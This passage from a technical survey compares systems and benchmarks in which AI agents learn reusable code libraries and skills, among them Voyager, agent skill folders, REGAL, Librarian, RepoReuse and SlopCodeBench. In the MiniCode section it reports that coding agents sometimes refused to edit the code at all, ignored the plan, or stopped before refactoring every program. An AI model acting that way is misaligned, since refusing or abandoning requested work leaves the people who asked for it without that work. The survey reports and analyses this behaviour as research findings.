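3. GPT-4 writes a new program, with the retrieved ones in its prompt, and the system runs it in the game.
4. A second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the agent has reached the goal. If not, the first copy revises the program, using this criticism, any error messages and feedback from the game.
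5. If a program succeeds within four rounds, the system adds it to the library with a short description. Otherwise it moves on to another goal.

Voyager has no compressor. Like Pang's ARC system, it stores whole programs, but each one is a named function that later programs can call. Here is a simplified example with two layers, which assumes that the agent has a pickaxe and is near a crafting table:

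```javascript
async function craftSticks(bot) {
  await mineBlock(bot, "oak_log", 1);
  await craftItem(bot, "oak_planks", 1);
  await craftItem(bot, "stick", 1);
}

async function craftStoneShovel(bot) {
  await craftSticks(bot);
  await mineBlock(bot, "stone", 1);
  await craftItem(bot, "stone_shovel", 1);
}
```

The shovel program doesn't repeat the steps for turning wood into sticks. A later program for a stone axe could call `craftSticks` as well.

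### How much Voyager's library helped

Wang and colleagues measured progress in prompting iterations, each one round of writing and running a program. Within 160 iterations, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents they tested. It was the only agent to make a diamond tool, but did so in only one of three runs.

Much of this lead came from parts of the system other than the library. Without its library, Voyager still made iron tools in all three runs, after an average of 29 iterations. The full system took 21, and AutoGPT, the best of the other agents, took 135. Choosing goals at random reduced the number of items found by 93%, and removing the check by the second copy of GPT-4 reduced it by 73%. Without the library, though, Voyager tended to stop making progress in the later stages, when goals require more prior steps.

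The library's effect is clearer in a second experiment, in which the agents started in a new world with no possessions and had up to 50 iterations to make a given item. The table shows the average number of iterations in successful runs, with the number of successes in brackets:

| Item | Voyager | Voyager without its library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) | 39 (1 of 3) |
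| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | none |
| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) | 30 (2 of 3) |

AutoGPT failed in all 12 runs without the library and succeeded in four with it, so the stored programs seem useful even to a different agent. But these results don't show how often new programs called old ones.

The comparison also matches the number of iterations rather than total compute, a weakness that the reuse audits found in many similar studies. The library makes every prompt longer, and the table leaves out the work of building it. If building it took the full 160 iterations, Voyager would recover them after about 15 goals like these, since it saved an average of about 11 iterations per goal.

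### From programs to folders of instructions

Today's coding agents keep a looser kind of library. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) defines an agent skill as a reusable package of procedures for a class of tasks. A skill is a folder containing an instruction file, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts, templates or reference material. Anthropic introduced this format in October 2025, and other companies' coding agents, including Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, now support skills too.

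At first, an agent sees only each skill's name and a short description. It opens the full instructions if the task seems to need them, so a user can install many skills without filling the model's context window. The language model usually chooses which skills to open, whereas Voyager used a search by meaning to choose programs.

One real skill, `hf-cli`, is for updating scripts that use an outdated command from the AI company Hugging Face. Its main rules look roughly like this:

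```text
name: hf-cli
description: Work with the Hugging Face Hub using the hf command.

- Replace every huggingface-cli command with its hf equivalent.
- Check the user's identity with "hf auth whoami".
- Authenticate with the HF_TOKEN environment variable.
  Do not add a login command.
```

When a program calls a learned function such as `craftSticks`, the computer runs exactly the stored code. But when an agent opens `hf-cli`, a language model reads the rules and writes the new script itself, so it may misunderstand or skip a rule. Unlike DreamCoder's functions, a skill that contains only instructions doesn't shorten the program. It may still help the model write the right program, much as documentation helps a human programmer.

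A skill with a script is closer to a learned function, because the agent can run the script without rewriting it. But Li and colleagues examined 767,430 public skills and found that 59.9% consisted of a single file of instructions.

Agents often don't follow those instructions fully. In *SKILL-USE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 177 tasks, each with one relevant skill, and counted only rules that a strong model would not follow without being told. Even after opening the skill, the most compliant models carried out only about 64% of the required steps, weighted by importance.

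Tessl, a company that runs a skill registry, reported higher scores in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026), which used 500 real skills and about 1,000 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88 out of 100 for following the instructions, while several cheaper models scored between 57 and 60. Han and colleagues' stricter choice of rules may explain part of the difference.

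Tests of skills often mix up three questions that have quite different answers: whether a good skill helps, whether an agent can write one, and whether it can find and apply the right one in a large collection.

### Do well-written skills help?

Li and colleagues tested supplied skills on 87 tasks, including software engineering, office work and science. They used 18 combinations of a language model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files and tools. Each combination attempted every task three times with skills and three times without. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

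*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that skills raised the average from 24.3% to 40.6% on an earlier version of SkillsBench. The tasks have changed and the models have improved since then, but the gain is still about 16 points.

Skills helped most in natural science, where the success rate rose from 42.0% to 70.8%. In software engineering it rose only from 37.6% to 49.2%, perhaps because the models' training already covered more of what those skills contain.

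More material wasn't always better. The success rate rose by 19.0 points on tasks with two or three skills, but by only 10.1 on tasks with four or more. Compact skills raised it by 19.0 points and exhaustive documentation by 0.7. Skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes because they led the agent to use a needlessly complicated method.

These averages are for favourable conditions, because Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter by quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The results therefore show how much a suitable skill can help, but they don't measure the benefit in ordinary work.

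Researchers also disagree about how general the supplied skills are. Li and colleagues screened them for answers to specific tasks, but Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that some still amount to a solution guide. In one task, the agent must identify days of flooding at American measuring stations. The three supplied skills explain how to download the water levels, give the address of the flood thresholds, and include code for counting the days.

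### Can agents write their own skills?

Li and colleagues also had three agents write skills for themselves. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote skills for it, with instructions not to solve it. A fresh session then attempted the task using only those skills. The table shows how the success rate changed, in percentage points:

| Agent | Success without skills | Change with supplied skills | Change with self-written skills |
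|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 | −11.5 |

Some of the self-written skills stated errors as fact. In other cases, the agent never found the skills in the second session, or writing them interfered with solving the task. The drop is therefore not due only to poorly written skills. These agents also wrote skills before solving anything, whereas Voyager stored a program only after it had apparently worked.

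Agents did better in *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 tasks with 100 variations in total. Six models wrote skills from a description of each task and one example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used the skills on all the variations, which tested whether they were reusable. It solved 10.2% without skills, 74.5% with skills written by people, and between 27.3% and 31.1% on average with generated skills, depending on how the models produced them.

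The generated skills worked about as well on new variations as on the original example. Their main weakness was omitting important parts of the procedure. The comparison somewhat favours the human-written skills, because Zhong and colleagues made sure that every variation was solvable with them. They also chose tasks that agents usually failed without a skill, which left plenty of room for improvement. Even so, the generated skills lowered the average score in one category of tasks, which included organising files and running simulations.

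Revising a skill helped only when the model got new information. In an experiment on office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revised its skills over four rounds. Its accuracy kept improving when it could question a teacher that had seen the human-written skills, but rose briefly and then fell sharply when it relied on its own review of each attempt.

Agents that write skills in this way are collecting advice more than building a library of functions. Depending on the method, 98.9% to 100% of the generated skills contained only instructions and no code, compared with 64.3% of those written by people.

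SkillGenBench is a harder test that requires models to extract skills from code repositories or long documents. In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of generating skills, each with six models, on 187 tasks. A single model, MiniMax-2.5, then attempted the tasks, with up to three tries each. On repository tasks, it solved 13.8% without skills and between 10.8% and 14.4% with them, depending on the method. On document tasks, it solved 23.4% without skills and between 21.4% and 25.0% with them. Individual scores have a margin of error of about five points, so most of these differences are too small to be meaningful.

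In most of these tests, the model knew the task when it wrote the skill. Zhou and colleagues also had two models write a library for a repository without knowing the tasks in advance, which is closer to what DreamCoder does. These libraries generally did worse than skills written for a known task, and sometimes worse than no skills.

VeriBase's library was more useful, but a proof assistant had checked its contents. Most skills have no comparable check, and written instructions are much harder to test than a function.

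### Finding the right skill among thousands

Most tests of skills start with the right skill for the task already chosen. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that, in practice, an agent has to choose from whatever its user has installed. The benchmark will compare performance with no skill, a hand-picked skill and a skill chosen automatically from a library, but only its design is published so far.

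Liu and colleagues have already tested this with 34,198 real skills and 84 SkillsBench tasks. They made the conditions more realistic step by step:

| Skills available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---:|---:|
| The right skills, with an order to read them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| The right skills, which the agent may ignore | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| The right skills mixed with unhelpful ones | 43.5% | 33.7% |
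| Five skills found by searching the collection | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| The same search, without the right skills in the collection | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Under the best conditions, skills raised Claude's success rate by 20 points. In the most realistic setting, the gain was three points, or about eight of 252 attempts. Most of the drop, 11.9 points, came from giving Claude a choice and adding unhelpful skills. Making it search the collection lowered the rate by another 3.4 points. Even when only the right skills were available, Claude opened all of them in 49% of its attempts.

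Li and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that finding skills is usually not the main obstacle. The two results are compatible because the agents in Li and colleagues' study had only a few relevant skills to choose from, and opening any one of them counted as finding a skill.

Finding the right skills in a large collection is also difficult. With the task description as the query, semantic search returned 47.0% of the right skills in its top five results. This rose to 65.5% when Claude could write several queries and inspect the results. Keyword search found only 26.6%, even when Claude wrote the queries.

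Han and colleagues' results show that recognising a skill and following it are separate abilities. In Claude Code, GLM-5.1 opened the relevant skill in only 32% of attempts, compared with 94% for Claude Opus 4.8. Once they opened it, both models followed the required steps equally closely. The harness also makes a large difference, since GLM-5.1 opened the skill in 71% of attempts when it ran in Codex instead.

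One remedy is to adapt the skills to each task. Liu and colleagues had Claude try the task, review the skills it had found and combine the useful parts into new ones before starting again. This raised its success rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the right skills were in the collection, but made almost no difference when they were not.

The method also worked on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks not designed around skills. Claude solved 57.7% of them without skills, 61.4% with skills from the collection and 65.5% after adapting those skills. But adapting the skills gave Claude an extra trial run at every task, which the version without skills didn't get, so some of the last gain may come from that.

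## REGAL and Librarian: turning existing Python programs into a shared library

REGAL and Librarian build libraries of code, unlike most agent skills. Both start with working Python programs and move their common parts into shared functions, so they can check each rewritten program against the original.

*ReGAL* describes a method that needs only 66 to 200 short programs, each with a description of its task. It has four steps:

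1. REGAL groups programs whose descriptions are similar in meaning and starts with the groups that have the shortest descriptions, since these are usually the easiest.
2. GPT-3.5 reads a whole group, along with the current library, and writes helper functions and new versions of the programs that use them.
3. REGAL runs each new program and compares the result with the original's. If they differ, GPT-3.5 gets the output or error message and tries again. Only functions that pass this check enter the library.
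4. Every few groups, GPT-3.5 revises functions that work in some programs but not in others. REGAL deletes those that still fail in most cases.

Suppose a group contains one program that draws a small nine-sided polygon and another that draws five of them around a point:

```python
# One polygon
for i in range(9):
    forward(2)
    left(40)

# Five polygons
for i in range(5):
    for j in range(9):
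        forward(2)
        left(40)
    left(72)
```

After refactoring, they share a function:

```python
def draw_small_9gon():
    for i in range(9):
        forward(2)
        left(40)

# One polygon
draw_small_9gon()

# Five polygons
for i in range(5):
    draw_small_9gon()
    left(72)
```

REGAL did learn a function with this name. It is less general than DreamCoder's polygon function, which takes the size and number of sides as parameters. But it is more useful than a function for the whole five-polygon figure, which would help only if the same figure came up again.

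### How much REGAL's functions helped

The researchers tested several language models with and without the library. TextCraft is a text game about making Minecraft items, and the last two rows are maths questions. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

| Problems | CodeLlama-13B, primitives only | CodeLlama-13B, with library | GPT-3.5, primitives only | GPT-3.5, with library |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
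| LOGO drawings | 45.6% | 57.1% | 36.9% | 49.3% |
| Date questions | 42.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| TextCraft | 18.8% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| MATH (algebra) | 14.0% | 17.6% | 43.2% | 55.4% |
| TabMWP | 29.1% | 27.9% | 87.4% | 89.2% |

Both versions had ten example programs in the prompt, so the library's advantage doesn't come from seeing more examples. But the comparison leaves out the compute needed to build the library and to read up to 20 of its functions for each problem. The models also rarely used the functions until the researchers told them to think first about which ones might be relevant, and that extra thinking may account for some of the gain.

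The researchers examined 25 drawings that CodeLlama-13B got right only with the library. In nine, the model without the library made a mistake inside a shape, such as a wrong angle, which a tested function prevents. In the other 16, the mistake was in the code around the shape. The library didn't contain that code, but using its functions may have left the model with less to work out.

In 13 other cases, the model failed with the library but succeeded without it. Seven of these failures came from mistakes in the code connecting the functions. With the library, half the examples in the prompt used helper functions, which left fewer examples of ordinary code to learn from. In four more cases, the model called a function that didn't exist or used one incorrectly.

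REGAL, like DreamCoder, does better when it starts with easy problems. When it went through the groups in random order, its accuracy on a separate set of drawings fell from 55.0% to 36.3%.

Removing functions from the library can also improve accuracy. In a version of TextCraft with unfamiliar items, the library raised accuracy from 7.8% to 11.4%. After REGAL deleted the functions that did badly on 20 tasks with such items, accuracy rose to 14.9%.

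### Librarian: several attempts instead of one

REGAL keeps a refactoring if it works, without checking whether another would have been better. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents Librarian, which generates several refactorings and chooses between them. Kevin Ellis, who led the work on DreamCoder, helped supervise the project. *Super Library Agent* (2026) uses Librarian as a baseline for building several applications around one library.

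Librarian also differs in its main purpose, which is to improve the programs it starts with, much as a developer might merge several similar scripts. DreamCoder and REGAL build libraries to help solve new problems.

Grouping programs by their task descriptions works badly for programming competitions, because the problem statements are designed to hide the algorithm. A puzzle about roads and one about a board game may both need a search for the shortest path. Librarian therefore has a language model summarise what each program's code does, and groups programs with similar summaries. When Kovačič and colleagues tried both methods on 4,596 competition programs, grouping by code summary produced groups with more consistent topic labels, such as "trees" or "graphs".

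Librarian then takes three programs at a time from a group:

1. A language model selects functions from the existing library that might be useful.
2. It writes eight candidate refactorings, each with its own new functions and rewritten programs.
3. Librarian runs the tests and rejects a candidate if any of its programs passes fewer tests than before.
4. Of the remaining candidates, it keeps the one with the lowest description length and adds the new functions to the library. If none remain, the original programs stay as they were.

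### Description length measured by a language model

For a library L and rewritten programs ρ′ₙ, Librarian minimises:

ℓ = −log p(L) + Σₙ −log p(ρ′ₙ | L)

If any rewritten program passes fewer tests than its original, ℓ is infinite. As in DreamCoder's formula, the first term measures the library and the second measures the programs, given the library. But p here is the probability that a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gives to the text of the code, while DreamCoder calculates probabilities from the weights of library functions. The model can easily predict code that resembles what people usually write, so such code counts as "short".

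Suppose a conventional function has 40 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. Its description length is about 6 bits. A cryptic version with only 12 tokens, each with a probability of 1/16, takes 48 bits. The conventional function has the shorter description length because its tokens are more predictable. Kovačič and colleagues wanted to avoid the almost unreadable code that programmers produce in Perl Golf, a game in which they compete to write the shortest program.

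This also means that a function with only one caller can be worth adding, because it reduces the total if splitting the code this way makes the code easier to predict.

In one example, the programs to be refactored solve three competition problems, two about shortest paths and one about the fewest moves between positions in a list. One refactoring had general functions such as `dijkstra`, a standard shortest-path algorithm. The other had functions such as `compute_min_moves_opposite_parity`, which is the whole solution to one of the problems, moved into the library. Both passed the tests, and Librarian chose the more general one.

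Kovačič and colleagues also checked whether people agree with this measure. Four of the researchers compared 19 pairs of refactorings without knowing the scores. Their choices agreed best with description length, but also agreed reasonably well with the number of tokens.

The revised version of *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* has a larger study, with 14 people and 129 judgments. Participants preferred refactorings chosen by description length to those chosen by the Maintainability Index, an older formula for how easy code is to maintain. They also preferred description length to token count, but this difference was not statistically significant. In a separate experiment on 15 groups of programs, choosing by description length produced functions that were called more often, on average, than those produced by choosing by token count.

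### Results on competition programs

MiniCode is a benchmark for this kind of refactoring. Each task is a collection of related programs with tests, and the system must write a shared library and change the programs to use it. The competition part has ten collections of 30 human-written solutions.

The table compares Librarian with two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with 100% as the description length of the original programs. The originals passed only 82% to 84% of the tests, depending on which collections are included:

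| System | Description length | Tests passed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Librarian, o4-mini | 53% | 90.7% |
| Codex, o4-mini | 83% | 74.2% |
| Codex, codex-mini | 87% | 82.0% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 3.7 | 107% | 82.5% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 77% | 84.4% |

Librarian's libraries had about ten functions each, and the programs called each function 5.2 times on average. But they called 38% of the functions only once, so the others must have averaged nearly eight calls.

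Librarian compressed the programs much more than the agents did, but its advantage in correctness is less certain. The paper's main text reports a pass rate of 82.5% for Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7, but the detailed results for eight collections average 93.9%, which is higher than Librarian's score. Librarian also rejects any refactoring that would lower the pass rate, so its score can't fall below that of the original programs. The agents could run the tests too, but nothing restored the original program if their version was worse.

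The result for codex-mini shows a weakness in using description length as the measure. In each of the eight collections, the pass rate and a standard measure of the code's complexity stayed exactly the same, and the code grew by about 230 tokens. Codex seems to have added a little code and left the programs almost unchanged, yet the description length fell by 13%. This is probably because the language model reads the library before it predicts each program, and almost any Python code makes the Python that follows easier to predict. This effect can't explain most of Librarian's improvement, because Librarian also reduced the number of tokens by about a third.

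### Do the libraries help with new problems?

Kovačič and colleagues tested this on REGAL's LOGO and date problems. They kept REGAL's way of grouping programs, but generated five refactorings for each group and chose the one with the lowest description length. With GPT-3.5, the share of new problems solved rose as follows:

| Problems | Primitives only | REGAL | REGAL with Librarian's selection |
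|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LOGO drawings | 36.9% | 49.3% | 69.9% |
| Date questions | 88.9% | 90.2% | 94.7% |

An increase from 49.3% to 69.9% on REGAL's 111 test drawings is about 23 more drawings. This is good evidence that the choice of library matters, because the same model uses each library to solve the same kind of problem. But the new version had five attempts at each refactoring instead of one, and Kovačič and colleagues didn't test choosing among them by token count or picking any candidate that passed the tests. The improvement therefore can't be credited to description length alone.

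### Why agents made whole repositories longer

The original version of MiniCode also included repositories written by language models. A model generated a software idea and several hypothetical users with different needs, then wrote a separate program for each user. Small programs had about 200 lines and large ones about 6,400. The agents had to put the common parts in a new package and make every program use it.

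Claude Code planned the work for the small repositories, and either Claude Code or Codex carried it out. The table gives the number of lines of code, followed by the description length as a percentage of the original's:

| Repositories | Original | Claude Code | Claude Code's plan, Codex's code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data processing | 474 | 1,084 (910%) | 645 (220%) |
| State machines | 619 | 2,271 (630%) | 686 (190%) |
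| Configuration | 949 | 922 (250%) | 626 (210%) |
| Command-line tools | 875 | 2,925 (400%) | 5,848 (310%) |
| Command-line forms | 352 | 855 (380%) | 1,366 (290%) |

Description length rose in every case. Line count usually rose too, but the two measures can move in opposite directions. Codex's refactored configuration code passed all the tests and had a third fewer lines than the original, but its description length doubled.

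With the large repositories, both measures rose in all ten collections, whether Claude Code used Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4. Description length ranged from 122% to 215% of the original. Most of the refactored programs still passed all their tests, but the agents had failed to simplify the code.

Kovačič and colleagues found three common causes. Agents often ignored the plan, especially when Codex had to carry it out. They also sometimes refused to edit the code at all. The researchers suspect this happens because the original code already passes its tests, and training may have rewarded the agents only for correct code. Agents also stopped before they had refactored every program, particularly in the larger competition collections.

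In other cases, Claude Code wrote a library but didn't use it. One data-processing program contained code like this:

```python
from datapipe.core import throttle_upstream as _throttle_upstream

def throttle_upstream(max_size):
    ...  # The complete function, written out again
```

The program imports the shared function under another name and then defines its own version. The library has therefore made the repository longer and left two copies of the function to maintain.

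### A better result on real software

The revised version of MiniCode replaces the invented repositories with files from Transformers and Diffusers, two widely used Hugging Face libraries. On ten Transformers files, Librarian used Claude Code to write 15 refactorings of each group of five files and then selected the best. This reduced the description length to 67.2% of the original, and the new code passed all the integration tests.

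The three best refactorings averaged 18 shared functions and classes, with 4.6 calls each. The shared code included parts common to many language models, such as the attention mechanism. Each refactoring took about half an hour to generate and test.

This result shows that an agent can extract a working library from real software, given enough attempts and a rule for choosing among them. The software had also changed, so it's unclear how much of the improvement over the earlier repository results came from Librarian's method.

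Librarian then used a library learned from five of the files to refactor five others, reducing their description length to 73% of the original. Programs called each library function three times on average, so the functions also suited code that Librarian had not learned them from. But the researchers report no comparison with refactoring the second group from scratch, so we don't know whether having a library in advance made the work easier or the result better.

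### Newer models and harder refactorings

No one seems to have published results for late-2026 models on MiniCode's original repositories, but similar benchmarks suggest that agents have improved. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* includes 70 refactoring tasks from real software, 14 of which involve moving duplicated code into a shared module. A solution has to pass the tests and meet a list of requirements written by experts, such as removing old code. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 54.8%. On a sample of 30 tasks, Anthropic's Opus models improved from under 20% to 45% in eight months.

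Unused libraries are still a problem. Scale AI reports that models often create the shared module but leave the original copy of the code in place, or fail to update some of the programs that should use the module. Incomplete changes are also common in *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 170 large refactorings in seven programming languages. The best model completed 41.2% of them, and failed attempts typically changed too few files.

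These tasks tell the agent what to change, whereas a system that learns a library has to discover what different pieces of code have in common. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on 100 refactorings from real projects. An attempt scored zero if it broke the tests. Otherwise, its score was the share of rules it met, such as replacing an old code pattern with the one human developers had chosen.

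GPT-5.2 scored 69.6% when it had a detailed description of the refactoring, but only 7.9% when it had a brief hint about which part of the code to improve. Making a plan first raised this to 15.1%. When a judge that knew the human solution selected the best of several plans, the score reached 20.6%. These scores are low partly because the test is strict, and a different refactoring might have been just as good. But Thillen and colleagues also found that the model made clear mistakes, such as fixing a misspelled class name while ignoring the larger problem.

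Even a successful refactoring may not make later work easier. In *Everything but the Software*, Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin (2026) had agents add ten features to a small Python package and then gave them a change request they had not seen. In some runs, the agents tidied the code after every feature. This made the code less complex, but the final package's pass rate on hidden tests was only 1.2 percentage points higher than when agents spent the extra time on the features.

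Tidying also cost about twice as much as adding the features alone. Agents using Gemini completed the later change in 8 of 21 runs after tidying, compared with 16 of 21 after reviewing the code without editing it. The experiment covered one small package, and the agents that didn't tidy already came within about three points of the maximum test score, so tidying might help more on a larger project.

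## RepoReuse and Super Library Agent: reuse in whole code repositories

Librarian is designed solely to create shared code, whereas an ordinary coding agent usually has to add a feature to a repository that already contains many useful functions, some of which the agent may have written itself. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoReuse, a benchmark that tests whether agents call those functions or write them again.

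RepoReuse has 75 chains of five tasks, set in five established Python libraries, including the plotting library seaborn. In each task, or turn, the agent adds a new file with three functions. It starts every turn with no memory of the previous ones, but its earlier code stays in the repository.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, generated the tasks. It started from one of the repository's internal functions and followed calls until it had a group of related functions. It then wrote a request, tests, and a reference solution that calls the functions in the group. From the second turn onward, the reference solution also calls functions from earlier turns.

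The request never names the repository functions, so the agent has to find them. But it lists and describes the agent's own earlier functions and encourages reuse, so the benchmark doesn't measure purely spontaneous reuse.

For each function that the reference solution calls, RepoReuse records whether the agent opened its code during that turn and whether the agent's new code calls it. RepoReuse also counts an existing function as rewritten if the agent's new code doesn't call that function but does call at least 80% of the functions it calls, such as four out of five. This check excludes functions that call fewer than three others.

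### Agents read less and duplicates accumulate

Ma and colleagues tested four language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.3), each with two harnesses, for a total of 3,000 turns. The table averages the eight combinations. The third row starts at turn 2, because an agent has no code of its own before that:

| Measure | First turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---:|---:|
| Relevant repository functions read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
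| Relevant repository functions called | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Agent's own relevant functions called | 83.9% | 69.1% |
| Chains with a rewritten function so far | 13.8% | 50.8% |

By the fifth turn, agents read far less of the relevant repository code than they had earlier, but they called almost as much of it. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agents repeated calls they had seen in their own earlier files.

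In every combination, agents opened at least 98.9% of their own relevant functions on average, yet called fewer of them as the chain went on, so failure to find the code can't explain the decline in the third row. In one seaborn chain, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote a function in turn 4 that centres numbers within groups. The turn 5 task required summaries of such centred numbers. The agent read its earlier function in full and then wrote the same logic again, in 262 lines. The reference solution called the function and took 68 lines. Both versions passed all ten tests.

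In the last row of the table, a chain with one rewritten function counts in every later turn. If each chain had a constant 13.8% chance per turn of gaining a rewritten function, about 52% of chains would contain one after five turns. The figures therefore show that duplicates accumulate, but not that agents produce them at an increasing rate.

Ma and colleagues report that pass rates barely changed over the five turns, so a benchmark that only runs tests would miss the duplicated code. The harm comes later, when someone has to fix the same mistake in two places or fixes it in only one.

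Some models reused much more code than others. With the OpenCode harness, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash called 76% of the relevant repository functions and passed every test in 72% of turns, compared with 51% and 30% for Qwen3.7-Plus. Reuse may help agents write correct code, but a more capable model could also be better at both.

### A short list works better than the full code

Ma and colleagues also varied what the request contained about earlier turns. They ran this experiment only with Qwen3.7-Plus in OpenCode, and the agent's earlier files stayed in the repository throughout:

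| Information in the request | Own functions called | Chains with a rewritten function by turn 5 | Tests passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing about earlier turns | 30.0% | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| List of earlier functions | 67.8% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| Complete earlier source code | 29.2% | 94.7% | 70.2% |

The list more than doubled reuse, but the complete source code had no effect on it. With the code in its prompt, the agent tended to rewrite the logic instead of importing it. Part of the list's advantage may come from a sentence encouraging reuse that accompanied the list but not the source code. However, the standard instructions in all three versions told the agent to reuse existing modules where that made sense.

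But with the list, the agent opened about half as many files per turn and called 50.5% of the relevant repository functions, compared with 58.9% without it. A summary of some functions seems to discourage an agent from looking for others.

### When rewriting may be reasonable

RepoReuse uses the reference solution as the standard for which functions an agent should have called, so an agent that solves the task equally well with other functions gets a lower score. The agents also had instructions not to change existing files, so if an earlier function almost fitted the new task, they couldn't generalise it as a human programmer might.

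Some of the earlier functions were also wrong. Qwen3.7-Plus failed at least one test in about 70% of its turns, and its faulty code stayed in the repository. Rewriting a faulty function can be better than calling it, but the agents never saw the tests, so they had no direct way to tell which functions were faulty.

Ma and colleagues left out the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Evidence about those models comes from a benchmark in which agents design the whole program themselves.

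### SlopCodeBench: how code decays as agents extend it

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build programs from an empty folder and then extend them in three to eight stages. One program searches source code, at first only for text in Python files. Later stages add other languages, searches for code with a given structure, and automatic corrections. An agent that writes the first version only for Python may have to rewrite much of it for the second.

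The benchmark has 36 such problems with 196 stages in total. The agent is told only how the program should behave externally, and doesn't see the tests or the requirements of later stages.

Orlanski and colleagues track two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates of other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in overly complex functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which starts at 1 for a simple function and rises by 1 with each branch or loop:

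mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of all functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has ten functions of nine lines, each with a complexity of 3, and one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20. The small functions have a mass of 3 × √9 = 9 each, or 90 together. The large one has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, so erosion is 200 ÷ 290, or 69%.

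Among the 15 agents in the original study, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to a program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It wrote nearly identical code for each of seven command-line options and never moved the common part into a helper.

The table compares agents with 473 open-source Python repositories. The last three rows come from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page, which includes newer models. An agent passes a stage only if its program passes all the tests for that stage and every earlier one:

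| Code | Stages passed | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open-source repositories | – | 19% | 34% |
| Average of 15 agents | – | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 32% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 24% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.8% | 24% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 16% | 56% |

GPT-6 Astra's code is less verbose than the average repository, so the duplication in RepoReuse may be less of a problem with the strongest models. But newer models still put much of the complexity into a few large functions, and they pass barely more stages than GPT-5.5 did.

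The low pass rates partly reflect strict scoring, since one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5's figure rises to 28.1% when only the current stage's tests are counted. The study doesn't show that untidy code causes the failures. The average pass rate on core features fell from 64.6% in the first stage to 35.5% in the last, but the later stages may also have been harder.

Orlanski and colleagues calculate that erosion grows about five times as fast in agents' code as in the repositories. This comparison is rough because agents add major features to a small new program at each stage, while many of the repositories are large and mature. One overgrown function affects the percentage much more in a small program than in a large one.

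Instructions to avoid wasteful code helped at the start, reducing GPT-5.5's average erosion from 49% to 21% and its verbosity from 32% to 21%. But in most cases the code still got worse from stage to stage, and the share of stages GPT-5.5 passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

There is some evidence of duplication in everyday development too. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) examined 617 pull requests (proposed changes) to crewAI, an open-source project. For each one, they recorded the highest similarity between a new function and an existing one. These scores averaged 0.29 for agents' changes and 0.15 for people's. However, a change that adds more functions has more chances of a high score, and these figures come from a single project. Across a larger set of Python projects, reviewers reacted no more negatively to agents' changes than to people's. Huang and colleagues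 suspect that reviewers check whether the code works and overlook duplication.

### Super Library Agent: one library for several applications

RepoReuse and SlopCodeBench leave the decision to share code to the agent. *Super Library Agent* describes a system that makes sharing a separate job. It builds a series of related applications, such as eight websites, around one library. The applications arrive two at a time in most experiments, and each round has five steps:

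1. A coding agent writes the new applications and can use whatever is already in the library.
2. A language model writes a one-sentence summary of each function, class or other sizeable piece of code.
3. An agent merges duplicated code within each new application.
4. A language model reads the summaries and proposes pieces that at least two applications have in common. An agent writes a general version of each one for the library and records where it came from and how to use it.
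5. Another agent goes through each application, old or new, and replaces local copies with calls to the library. It also gets a list of other files that depend on the code it is changing.

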